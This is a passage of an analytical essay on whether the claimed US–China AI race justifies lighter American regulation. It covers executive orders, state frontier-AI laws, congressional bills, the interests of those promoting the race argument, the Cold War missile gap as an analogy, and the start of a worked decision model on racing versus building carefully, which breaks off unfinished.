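Some opponents of the order cited China before R1 appeared. When the investor Marc Andreessen explained in July 2024 why he supported Trump, he objected to burdening American companies "while China lights up on this". He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had discussed their proposals with Trump at a dinner. They may have strengthened Trump's resolve, but he had promised to repeal the order months before the platform, and he was reversing much of what Biden had done. Fortune (2025) also linked the new policy to Elon Musk's complaints about "woke AI". Trump would very probably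 have repealed the order even if China had no AI industry.

Sacks's comparison with China was also misleading. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Those rules may not have slowed DeepSeek's research much, but Biden's requirement that companies report test results to the US government would probably not have slowed American research much either.

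### What DeepSeek changed

R1 had more influence on what came after the repeal. On 27 January 2025, investors' alarm about DeepSeek wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks, and Trump called the company's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". But when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek endangered national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" that would make AI cheaper, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025).

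Analysts expected the success of DeepSeek's R1 model to bring more federal support for American AI, but Trump had announced some of the best-known support, the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, days before the stock market fell. The clearest policy response to R1 was probably the temporary ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which restricted an American company.

R1 also gave opponents of regulation an example they could reuse. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots". He objected to bans on new data centres and to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that he had recommended the same approach for years, so he would presumably have opposed pre-approval even without Kimi K3.

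Kimi K3 could equally be a reason for more testing. As Axios pointed out, American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights. This weakens the case for keeping similar American models off the market, because attackers could use the Chinese one. It is also a reason to test the best American models early, since defenders can learn from the results what attackers may be able to do a few months later.

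### The AI Action Plan

Trump commissioned the AI Action Plan in an executive order of 23 January 2025, four days before he described DeepSeek as a wake-up call. Roll Call (2025) reported that officials had 180 days to write a plan "free from ideological bias". DeepSeek therefore probably did not prompt the plan, but it could have influenced the contents.

The published plan centred on China. Its opening described a race for "global dominance", and it argued that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" to keep their lead. OpenAI had encouraged this view in its comments on the plan, warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

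Some of the changes had little to do with competition. Arbel and Tokson note that the plan called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Removing them would not make models more capable or let companies release models sooner, but it fit the January order's demand for AI without ideological bias. Competition with China explains the plan's export programme better than its approach to regulation.

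The plan also had few federal rules to remove, because Trump had already repealed Biden's order and Congress had never passed a broad AI law. It mattered more as a commitment not to write new rules.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters constantly cited China. The leader of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements carried the warning "we can't let China get the upper hand". The moratorium still failed to become law.

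Trump then tried to discourage state laws with an executive order in December 2025. It directed action against them on the grounds that AI dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Fortune (2026). The next month Sacks said that 1,200 different state laws could make America lose the race. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so only Congress or the courts could remove the ones already passed.

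Companies would want a single set of rules even without a foreign rival, because complying with many different ones is expensive. Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that people use the race narrative to "unlock" policies such as preemption, which should be judged on their own merits. The race argument also offers little basis for choosing between federal and state regulation, since one strict federal law could slow companies more than several similar, undemanding state laws.

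OpenAI has cited competition with China to oppose inconsistent state rules, but it has supported some state regulation. In August 2025 its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that Chinese companies would benefit from state rules that "burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked the state to exempt developers from its requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, an Illinois bill similar to the laws in California and New York. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quoted Lehane saying that if enough large states agreed, they would "de facto create a national standard".

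Lehane's earlier complaint was about inconsistent rules, so he had not contradicted himself. But OpenAI's support suggests that it did not expect these requirements to make it lose the race. Semafor reported that the White House had approved OpenAI's efforts in the states, despite Trump's order.

The three state laws apply to large frontier developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

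| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

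These laws are the strongest evidence that competition with China does not prevent regulation. Illinois adopted compulsory audits in July 2026, the same month that Kimi K3 led some commentators to say China had caught up.

However, California's new law is milder than SB 1047. It mainly makes companies disclose how they manage risks, whereas SB 1047 would also have required them to be able to shut their models down. Opponents of SB 1047 may have persuaded legislators to require less, but they had warned much more about harm to California's economy than about competition with China.

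### The postponed order of May 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was considering some AI oversight of its own. In April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding software flaws. In May, 32 House members from both parties asked the White House to respond to the same danger. Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's political movement wanted the president to require testing of advanced models.

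The administration's draft order was much milder. As Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) explain in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, it would have set up a voluntary system with three steps:

1. The National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to be covered.
2. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before release.
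3. The government and selected partners could then find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had the model.

The draft also stated that nothing in this section authorised compulsory licensing.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called it off about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to endanger that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Sacks had telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on a concern that voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and let China take the lead.

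News reports gave other explanations for the postponement of Trump's AI executive order. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). People cited in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend the signing.

The industry was divided. Semafor reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had helped persuade the White House. According to Demystify, Musk denied this, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system.

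Twelve days later Trump signed an order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The signed order gave the Commerce Department a role, and it cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

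China's position had hardly changed in twelve days, so fear of China was not a decisive objection to government testing. That fear may explain the shorter period, but companies would have wanted one anyway so they could release their products sooner.

#### How much of the lead would a review cost?

If Chinese models are four to eight months behind, a review that delayed a release by the full 90 days would use up three-eighths to three-quarters of the American lead, while a 30-day delay would use up an eighth to a quarter. So the change could matter to someone who thinks a few months are decisive.

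The actual setback would probably be smaller. The government could test the model while the company ran its own tests, and engineers could keep using the model to build its successor. A later release would also delay Chinese companies that wanted to train on the model's answers. A review would slow sales more than research, and research matters most in a race to superintelligence.

#### What the order changed

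*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the signed order as a fundamental change from a hands-off approach. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as modest as federal intervention could be. Both views were largely right, because Trump accepted in the order that the government should examine frontier models but did not require any company to submit one. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he kept the statement ruling out compulsory licensing.

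Only ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which took two Anthropic models off the market. The administration was therefore willing to restrict a company when it saw an immediate danger, even without a regular system for doing so.

Attempts to create a more permanent system have made less progress. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that another draft order, for a body through which frontier developers would regulate themselves, had stalled. In October 2026 Trump instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

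### Congress

Members of Congress use China to argue both for and against restrictions. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a bill requiring some chips to verify their location was about "winning the AI arms race". Senator Jim Banks, another Republican, wrote of a "dual mandate" to win the race and deal with critical security challenges.

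Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead in AI.

Some of these positions are compatible, since a country could track its chips, test its models and still leave developers largely free. But the need to beat China does not determine how much testing is enough, or when a rule does more harm than good. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, was worried that talk of beating China had become a substitute for policy. He told a hearing in January 2026 that "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

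By early December 2026, a month after the midterm elections, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how strict they are:

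- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

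The three proposals show that the argument about racing China has not ended the debate over regulation, but none of them has become law. Only one Republican backed the SAFE AI Act, the most demanding of the three. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Johnson cited China that month when he rejected a moratorium on AI development.

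The race argument has probably made federal legislation harder to pass, but it is difficult to say by how much. In the months before the November elections, Congress also had few working days left, and political groups aligned with rival AI companies were spending millions on candidates. Warnings about China may influence Congress more than state legislatures because Congress is responsible for national security. Another possible factor is that the leading companies had accepted the Illinois bill, whereas a national standard had much less political support.

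### Do voters accept the trade-off?

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI and also worry about the technology. Roll Call collected several polls:

- In a survey of RAND's American Life Panel in spring 2025, 37% of respondents rated US leadership in AI development and use as "critical".
- In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 80% said they were concerned about AI, and 70% thought it would probably lead to fewer job opportunities.
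- NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026. A third said neither party would be good at handling AI, while 20% favoured the Republicans and 19% the Democrats.

None of these results shows whether voters would accept weaker safety rules to stay ahead of China. Someone can consider American leadership critical and still want compulsory testing, while someone who fears losing a job may have no view on testing. A better poll would describe a particular rule to everyone in the sample and warn half of them that it might help China. The difference in support between the two halves would show how persuasive the race argument is.

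Dan Cassino, who directs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, thought the narrative of a race with China might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he noted that politicians had also asked voters to accept higher energy prices for the sake of national security in the war with Iran, and that voters "by and large aren't buying that". This is only an analogy for AI regulation, because voters would notice a higher electricity bill immediately but a missing safety test only after something went wrong.

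### Would fewer rules make the country safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the idea that a country gains security by giving up regulation. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to stating this belief for military AI when he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson).

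Abiri argues that this strategy makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. A temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. The extra speed benefits national security more than the missing safeguards harm it.

If any one of them is false, the case for deregulation fails. Abiri thinks all three are.

He disputes the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages understate the gap, since Chinese models still trail by months. But a lead of a few months is far from lasting, so his conclusion holds unless one country can use that time to gain a permanent advantage.

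His case against the second assumption is weaker. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. But much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. A car company can spend years adapting to an emissions standard, while a frontier model may be out of date before a slow regulator finishes testing it.

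Supporters of testing also accept that it has drawbacks. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former Senate adviser, called it a reasonable idea but said it could come at a "very large cost to innovation and speed of development". Frazier and Rozenshtein considered a 90-day review worthwhile but agreed that participating companies would release their models later than others. They also feared that officials could use secret tests and early access to favour particular companies.

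In his third argument, Abiri expects that without safeguards the main dangers will at first be cyberattacks and disinformation, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Regulation can address some of these directly, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Making an American company faster would not protect anyone from a terrorist using that company's model.

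The best reply is that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese company publishes an equally dangerous model five months later, keeping the American one off the market only postpones the danger. Vice President Vance has warned that Americans who paused to focus on safety could find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Abiri's article is more convincing as a case against abandoning safeguards altogether than as a defence of any rule that slows companies down.

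The title also fits China poorly. Abiri fears that each country will deregulate in response to the others, but China has kept extensive rules while the United States has removed some of its own. Europe, which agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules, fits the description better.

If dangerous abilities spread within months, the most useful rules make good use of those months. A month of government testing can let banks and hospitals repair their software before attackers have a comparable Chinese model, but a month spent waiting for an understaffed agency to begin testing has no such benefit. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had enough resources to review so many. Hiring more testers would therefore protect both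 safety and speed, without requiring Congress to decide how close China is to catching up.

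## Who promotes the race argument, and does it matter that they gain from it?

Many of the most prominent groups promoting the race argument gain from it, especially AI developers, defence contractors and investors. Others, including security officials and researchers who fear an AI catastrophe, have less obvious motives. If someone gains from a claim about China, that is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false. Some critics of the race argument have interests too.

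### Two studies of the promoters

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has led much of the work on this question. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he compared what Americans say about an AI race with how people in China discuss AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his main finding that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He found that the stronger versions of the story came almost entirely from the West, and that many of its prominent promoters stood to gain investment, looser rules or influence.

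Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that AI might one day let the leading country keep its lead indefinitely, but he saw no sign that China was trying to get there first. His method depends on public statements, and Chinese officials and executives speak under tight political control, so their silence about a race is weaker evidence than silence from their American counterparts would be. The paper also came out before Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the company's goal, and before the leak of DeepSeek's meeting with investors.

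Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the second study, *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu's article in Transformer, largely based on the study, covers 2017 to spring 2026 and draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, and people's investments and former jobs. According to the article, people who expected AGI soon used the race argument under Biden to call for chip controls, while investors and companies close to the White House have used it under Trump to call for lighter regulation and more exports.

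Examples like these show that people who stand to gain from the race argument use it, but not that they use it because they stand to gain. Showing that would require a comparison with people who have nothing to gain. It is also hard to tell from these examples which government decisions would have been different without the lobbying.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) draws its evidence from the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI development to American values, and several senators then made the same link. But the order in which they spoke is weak evidence of who persuaded whom, because at least one senator, Ted Cruz, had been warning about China since 2016.

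These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and Amadori and colleagues rely on his work. He had worried about talk of a race for years. In 2017 he and Cave considered in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* whether such talk could lead developers to neglect safety. He may have seen the problem early, or he may since have been quicker to notice evidence that fitted his view.

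### What the companies said

#### Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg has used the argument for many years against different threats to his company. He gave his 2018 warning about face recognition at a U.S. Senate hearing, published as *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data*, after a senator asked what kind of regulation would not help. VentureBeat reported that he accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition but wanted them to remain free to innovate. His talking points for the hearing also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

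Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* called Zuckerberg's remark on face recognition slightly odd for a hearing about privacy, but noted that China had three billion-dollar companies specialising in it and the United States had none. Zuckerberg was therefore right that China was ahead, but China's lead came largely from state surveillance, so it was a poor reason for the United States to relax its privacy rules. Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021, citing public concern, which suggests that keeping up with China was not essential to the company.

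Two years before the hearing, Zuckerberg was trying to win the Chinese government's favour. In August 2026 he called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

#### OpenAI

The most serious example is Sam Altman's reported claim to US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", because he described a specific programme while asking for billions of dollars. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) says that American intelligence agencies found no evidence that the programme existed. OpenAI eventually got billions from Microsoft instead. The account of Altman's 2017 claim comes from a *New Yorker* article published nine years later, so it may depend partly on what officials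 remembered.

By 2025 OpenAI was using China to support almost everything it wanted from Washington. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster data centre construction, more use of AI in government and permission to train on copyrighted work. Without them, OpenAI wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI".

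OpenAI mentioned China only once in its 2024 letter against California's SB 1047. Its later federal submission mentioned China more often, but it was also longer and covered more subjects, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that OpenAI chose the race argument partly to suit a federal audience. Other companies made similar choices. Abiri found that Google's submission described a "global AI competition" and that Anthropic's also cited China's progress.

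#### Scale AI

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that said "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale AI prepared data for training AI models and sold services to the military, including through a $249 million deal in 2022.

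Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That may have been true of some kinds of government spending, but private investment in AI is far higher in the United States.

Wang has also argued for caution. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that officials in a race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI for fear of falling behind. They also opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because it could provoke China. A company can therefore profit from talk of a race even if its leader has serious doubts about racing.

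### Political spending

AI companies and investors have spent heavily to spread the argument. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, used Facebook and television advertisements to warn that the United States was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive said that conflicting state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

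That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in state elections.

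These groups make supporting regulation politically risky, whether or not voters care about China. Members of Congress who fear a hostile advertising campaign may repeat the race argument because it gives them a respectable reason to oppose a bill. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the money behind it.

The companies disagree about whether to sell chips to China. Nvidia argues for it and Anthropic argues against it, and their interests help explain why, but either policy would disappoint some of the industry. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but together that was only about 2.5% of the $239 million it raised.

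### Promoters with other motives

#### Security officials

Security officials rarely profit directly, but their departments can gain money and authority. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's requested AI budget rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Officials also see secret intelligence, so they may know about dangers that the public does not. This access is a reason to take them seriously, but it also makes their mistakes harder to correct.

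#### The China commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The leading recommendation in its 2024 report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

One of the twelve commissioners, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to the military and could have gained from a large government programme. He later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state. His tie to Palantir cannot explain why the other commissioners agreed. They more likely agreed because a body set up to look for threats from China tends to find them and propose large responses.

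#### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to superintelligence. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

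Aschenbrenner's fund gives him a reason to keep promoting the expansion, but a sincere believer might also have set one up. The fund is much stronger evidence of his confidence in AI than of his view of China, since his investments could succeed whether or not China was racing, as long as American companies kept building.

#### Supporters of chip controls

Some people promote the race because they worry about AI safety and think a comfortable lead would make powerful AI easier to control. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in a 2024 essay, crediting the idea to a draft from the think tank RAND. Allied democracies would develop AI quickly, deny their rivals chips, and share the benefits with countries that accepted their terms.

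Open Philanthropy, a foundation that tries to prevent global catastrophes, gave money to RAND and to CSET, the Georgetown research centre where some designers of the chip controls had worked. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. These supporters may be sincere and still underestimate how much their policies help American companies, particularly Anthropic.

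### The critics' ties

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication disclosed in Liu's article. It also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation has therefore supported a publication that criticises the race argument as well as institutions that helped shape the chip controls. Its money alone is unlikely to have determined either side's conclusions.

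Other critics have more at stake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* has four authors, two from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and two from the AI company Conjecture. They want an international agreement to limit AI, which would be easier to reach if China were not racing. Paul Triolo, who criticised the chip controls in The Cairo Review, works for a consultancy that advises companies doing business with China. The Chinese government would also benefit if Washington stopped treating it as a threat.

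### The missile gap

Americans have often compared AI with the space race. Soon after China published its 2017 AI plan, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS did so in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. The Intercept (2019) objected that such comparisons leave out the nuclear missiles built alongside the rockets, and that nobody had defined what beating China would mean. The missile race is a better comparison, because Americans greatly overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

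In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the world's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In December American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 ICBMs ready by mid-1959 at the latest, about 100 one year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first ones. They revised these numbers several times.

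| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBMs | Date they applied to |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 | Between 1960 and 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 |

The Soviet Union had about four in 1961, so the first prediction was more than a hundred times too high. The United States already had several dozen.

Several groups gained from the error. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and its supporters tended to give the highest estimates. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, drew on information from an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained too. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which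 made his country look stronger than it was.

The intelligence analysts were probably sincere. They worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it gave them high priority, and assumed it would build that many. But its first ICBM was huge, slow to fuel and hard to protect, so Khrushchev built only a few and waited for a better design. Someone who concludes from the quality of Chinese models that China must be racing to superintelligence makes the same mistake of inferring what a country is doing from what it could do.

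Satellite photographs eventually settled the dispute over the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had flown over parts of the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1960 without finding large numbers of missiles, but believers in the gap could say the missiles were elsewhere. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but did not want to reveal the secret flights. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 later satellites had covered most of the likely missile sites, and the agencies cut their estimate sharply.

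The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Fear of the gap may have helped start the expansion, but it cannot explain why the expansion continued after officials knew that America was ahead. By then the Air Force, the manufacturers and many members of Congress had other reasons to want the missiles.

### The German atomic bomb

The original Manhattan Project shows that people can overestimate a rival without seeking profit. After German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, refugee scientists, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Their fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists and started a uranium programme in 1939. But by mid-1942, as the American project expanded, the German authorities had decided against a full-scale bomb effort. In late 1944 an Allied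 intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far behind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that Germany had no bomb. The work continued even though fear of a German bomb no longer drove it, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

### Where the comparisons fail

Missiles are easier to count than AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of it are imprecise. Satellite images can show large data centres but not what the computers inside are doing. A better training method might not be visible from outside.

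The missile gap was also a mistake about weapons that did not exist, while China's models do exist and anyone can test the open-weight ones. The main uncertainty is what the Chinese government intends to do, and photographs might not have revealed Soviet intentions in 1961 either.

Khrushchev encouraged Americans to believe in the missile gap, but the Chinese government has not claimed to be close to superintelligence. American beliefs about an AI race therefore depend less on a rival's boasting than beliefs about the missile gap did.

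Missile and AI races may differ most in the consequences of underestimating a rival. A country with fewer missiles could still deter an attack if enough of them would survive it. But underestimating a rival in AI might be disastrous if the first country to build superintelligence could disarm all the others. This is a reason to investigate warnings about China even when they seem unlikely, but not to accept every policy justified by them, especially since a race could also increase the risk of losing control of AI.

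### How much should a promoter's interest count?

Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the race argument probably believe it and others may be exaggerating. They compare the technology industry with earlier groups that had special access to information and exaggerated foreign threats. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) goes further, saying that talk of an AGI arms race justifies huge investments and lets companies shape rules in their own favour. But the race argument can serve companies' interests and still be true.

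Probability helps explain what an interest changes. A warning is informative if people are much more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false. In symbols:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if true) ÷ P(warning if false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence. A company that would profit from a race might warn of this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so its warning would raise the probability only to about 34%. A specialist with nothing to gain might warn of it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the same warning would raise the probability to about 63%.

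The numbers are invented, but they show that an interested party's warning should count for little. The warning should not count against the claim, and any evidence the company provides should still be judged separately. If OpenAI published satellite photographs of an enormous secret data centre in China, its motives would hardly matter once others had confirmed the photographs.

### Error, exaggeration or a correct warning?

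Outsiders cannot directly know what promoters believe, but some evidence would help them tell whether a warning is right, honestly mistaken or deliberately exaggerated.

| Evidence | Honest mistake | Deliberate exaggeration | Correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Match public claims | Express doubts that the public never hears | Match public claims |
| Reaction to contrary evidence | The speaker changes their mind | The speaker repeats the claim or finds another | The evidence turns out to be weak or incomplete |
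| Policies the speaker supports | Include some that cost them money | Nearly all benefit them | Include some that cost them money |
| Independent investigation | Finds no such programme | Finds no such programme | Finds budgets, chips and staff |

Altman's claim from 2017 fails the last test, since the intelligence agencies found no evidence of the programme. It is less clear whether he believed it. One official thought it was a sales pitch, but emails or notes from the time would be much better evidence. Zuckerberg has invoked China in different ways over time, which looks more like convenience than settled belief, though his claim about face recognition was correct.

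OpenAI supports the Illinois safety law, which could cost it money. A company could fear China and still consider some rules worth the cost, so this support does not show that OpenAI's warnings about China are insincere.

Judging whether the warnings are correct requires evidence about China itself. So far, that evidence supports warnings about Chinese companies' ambitions better than warnings about a state-led race.

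Promoters can also help make their warnings come true. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its plan to win a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If China did start racing a few years later, American promoters would seem to have been right, even though their warnings might have helped cause it.

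The best way to reduce this problem is to make predictions that evidence could disprove. The missile estimates included numbers and dates, so satellite photographs could prove them wrong. Most claims that China is racing to build superintelligence include neither. Officials and companies making these claims could say how many chips they expect a Chinese programme to use, who would run it and when signs of it should appear. If those signs did not appear on time, whoever made the claim would have to revise it or explain what they had missed.

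## If rivals are not racing, can the United States safely slow down?

If China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, slowing down would probably make the United States safer, as long as rushing is fairly dangerous and the United States would usually stay ahead even at a slower pace. If China is racing, slowing down is harder to justify, but it would still be right if rushing were dangerous enough. China's intentions therefore matter most to people who think the danger of rushing is moderate.

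### The two arguments

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind most calls to race. AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, national security depends on who that is, and another country is racing or likely to. To conclude that the United States must not slow down, one also has to assume something about China's speed and the danger of haste. The race argument then runs as follows:

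1. China is trying to build superintelligence first, or soon will be.
2. China is close enough behind that a slower United States would lose its lead.
3. Whoever is first could dominate everyone else for good, so a Chinese lead would be a disaster.
4. Haste adds less danger than losing would.
5. So the United States should not slow down.

The argument for restraint answers the same questions differently:

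1. China is not trying to build superintelligence first.
2. China is far enough behind, and short enough of chips, that a slower United States would usually stay ahead.
3. A Chinese lead would be bad for Americans but much better than a catastrophe.
4. Haste makes it considerably more likely that people lose control of AI, which would harm Americans whoever built it.
5. So the United States should slow down.

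The two sides disagree about what the rival is trying to achieve, how fast it is moving, how much being first matters and how dangerous it is to rush. They need not disagree about all four. For example, someone who is sure that China is racing may still favour restraint because they think rushing is too dangerous, while someone who is sure that it is not racing may see so little danger that they think slowing down is pointless.

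### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these disagreements interact. The United States chooses between haste and care, where care means building more slowly, with more testing and safety research, but not stopping. A safe American lead is worth 1, a safe rival lead 0.3 and a catastrophe 0. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if the country that finishes first was hasty and 5% if it was careful.

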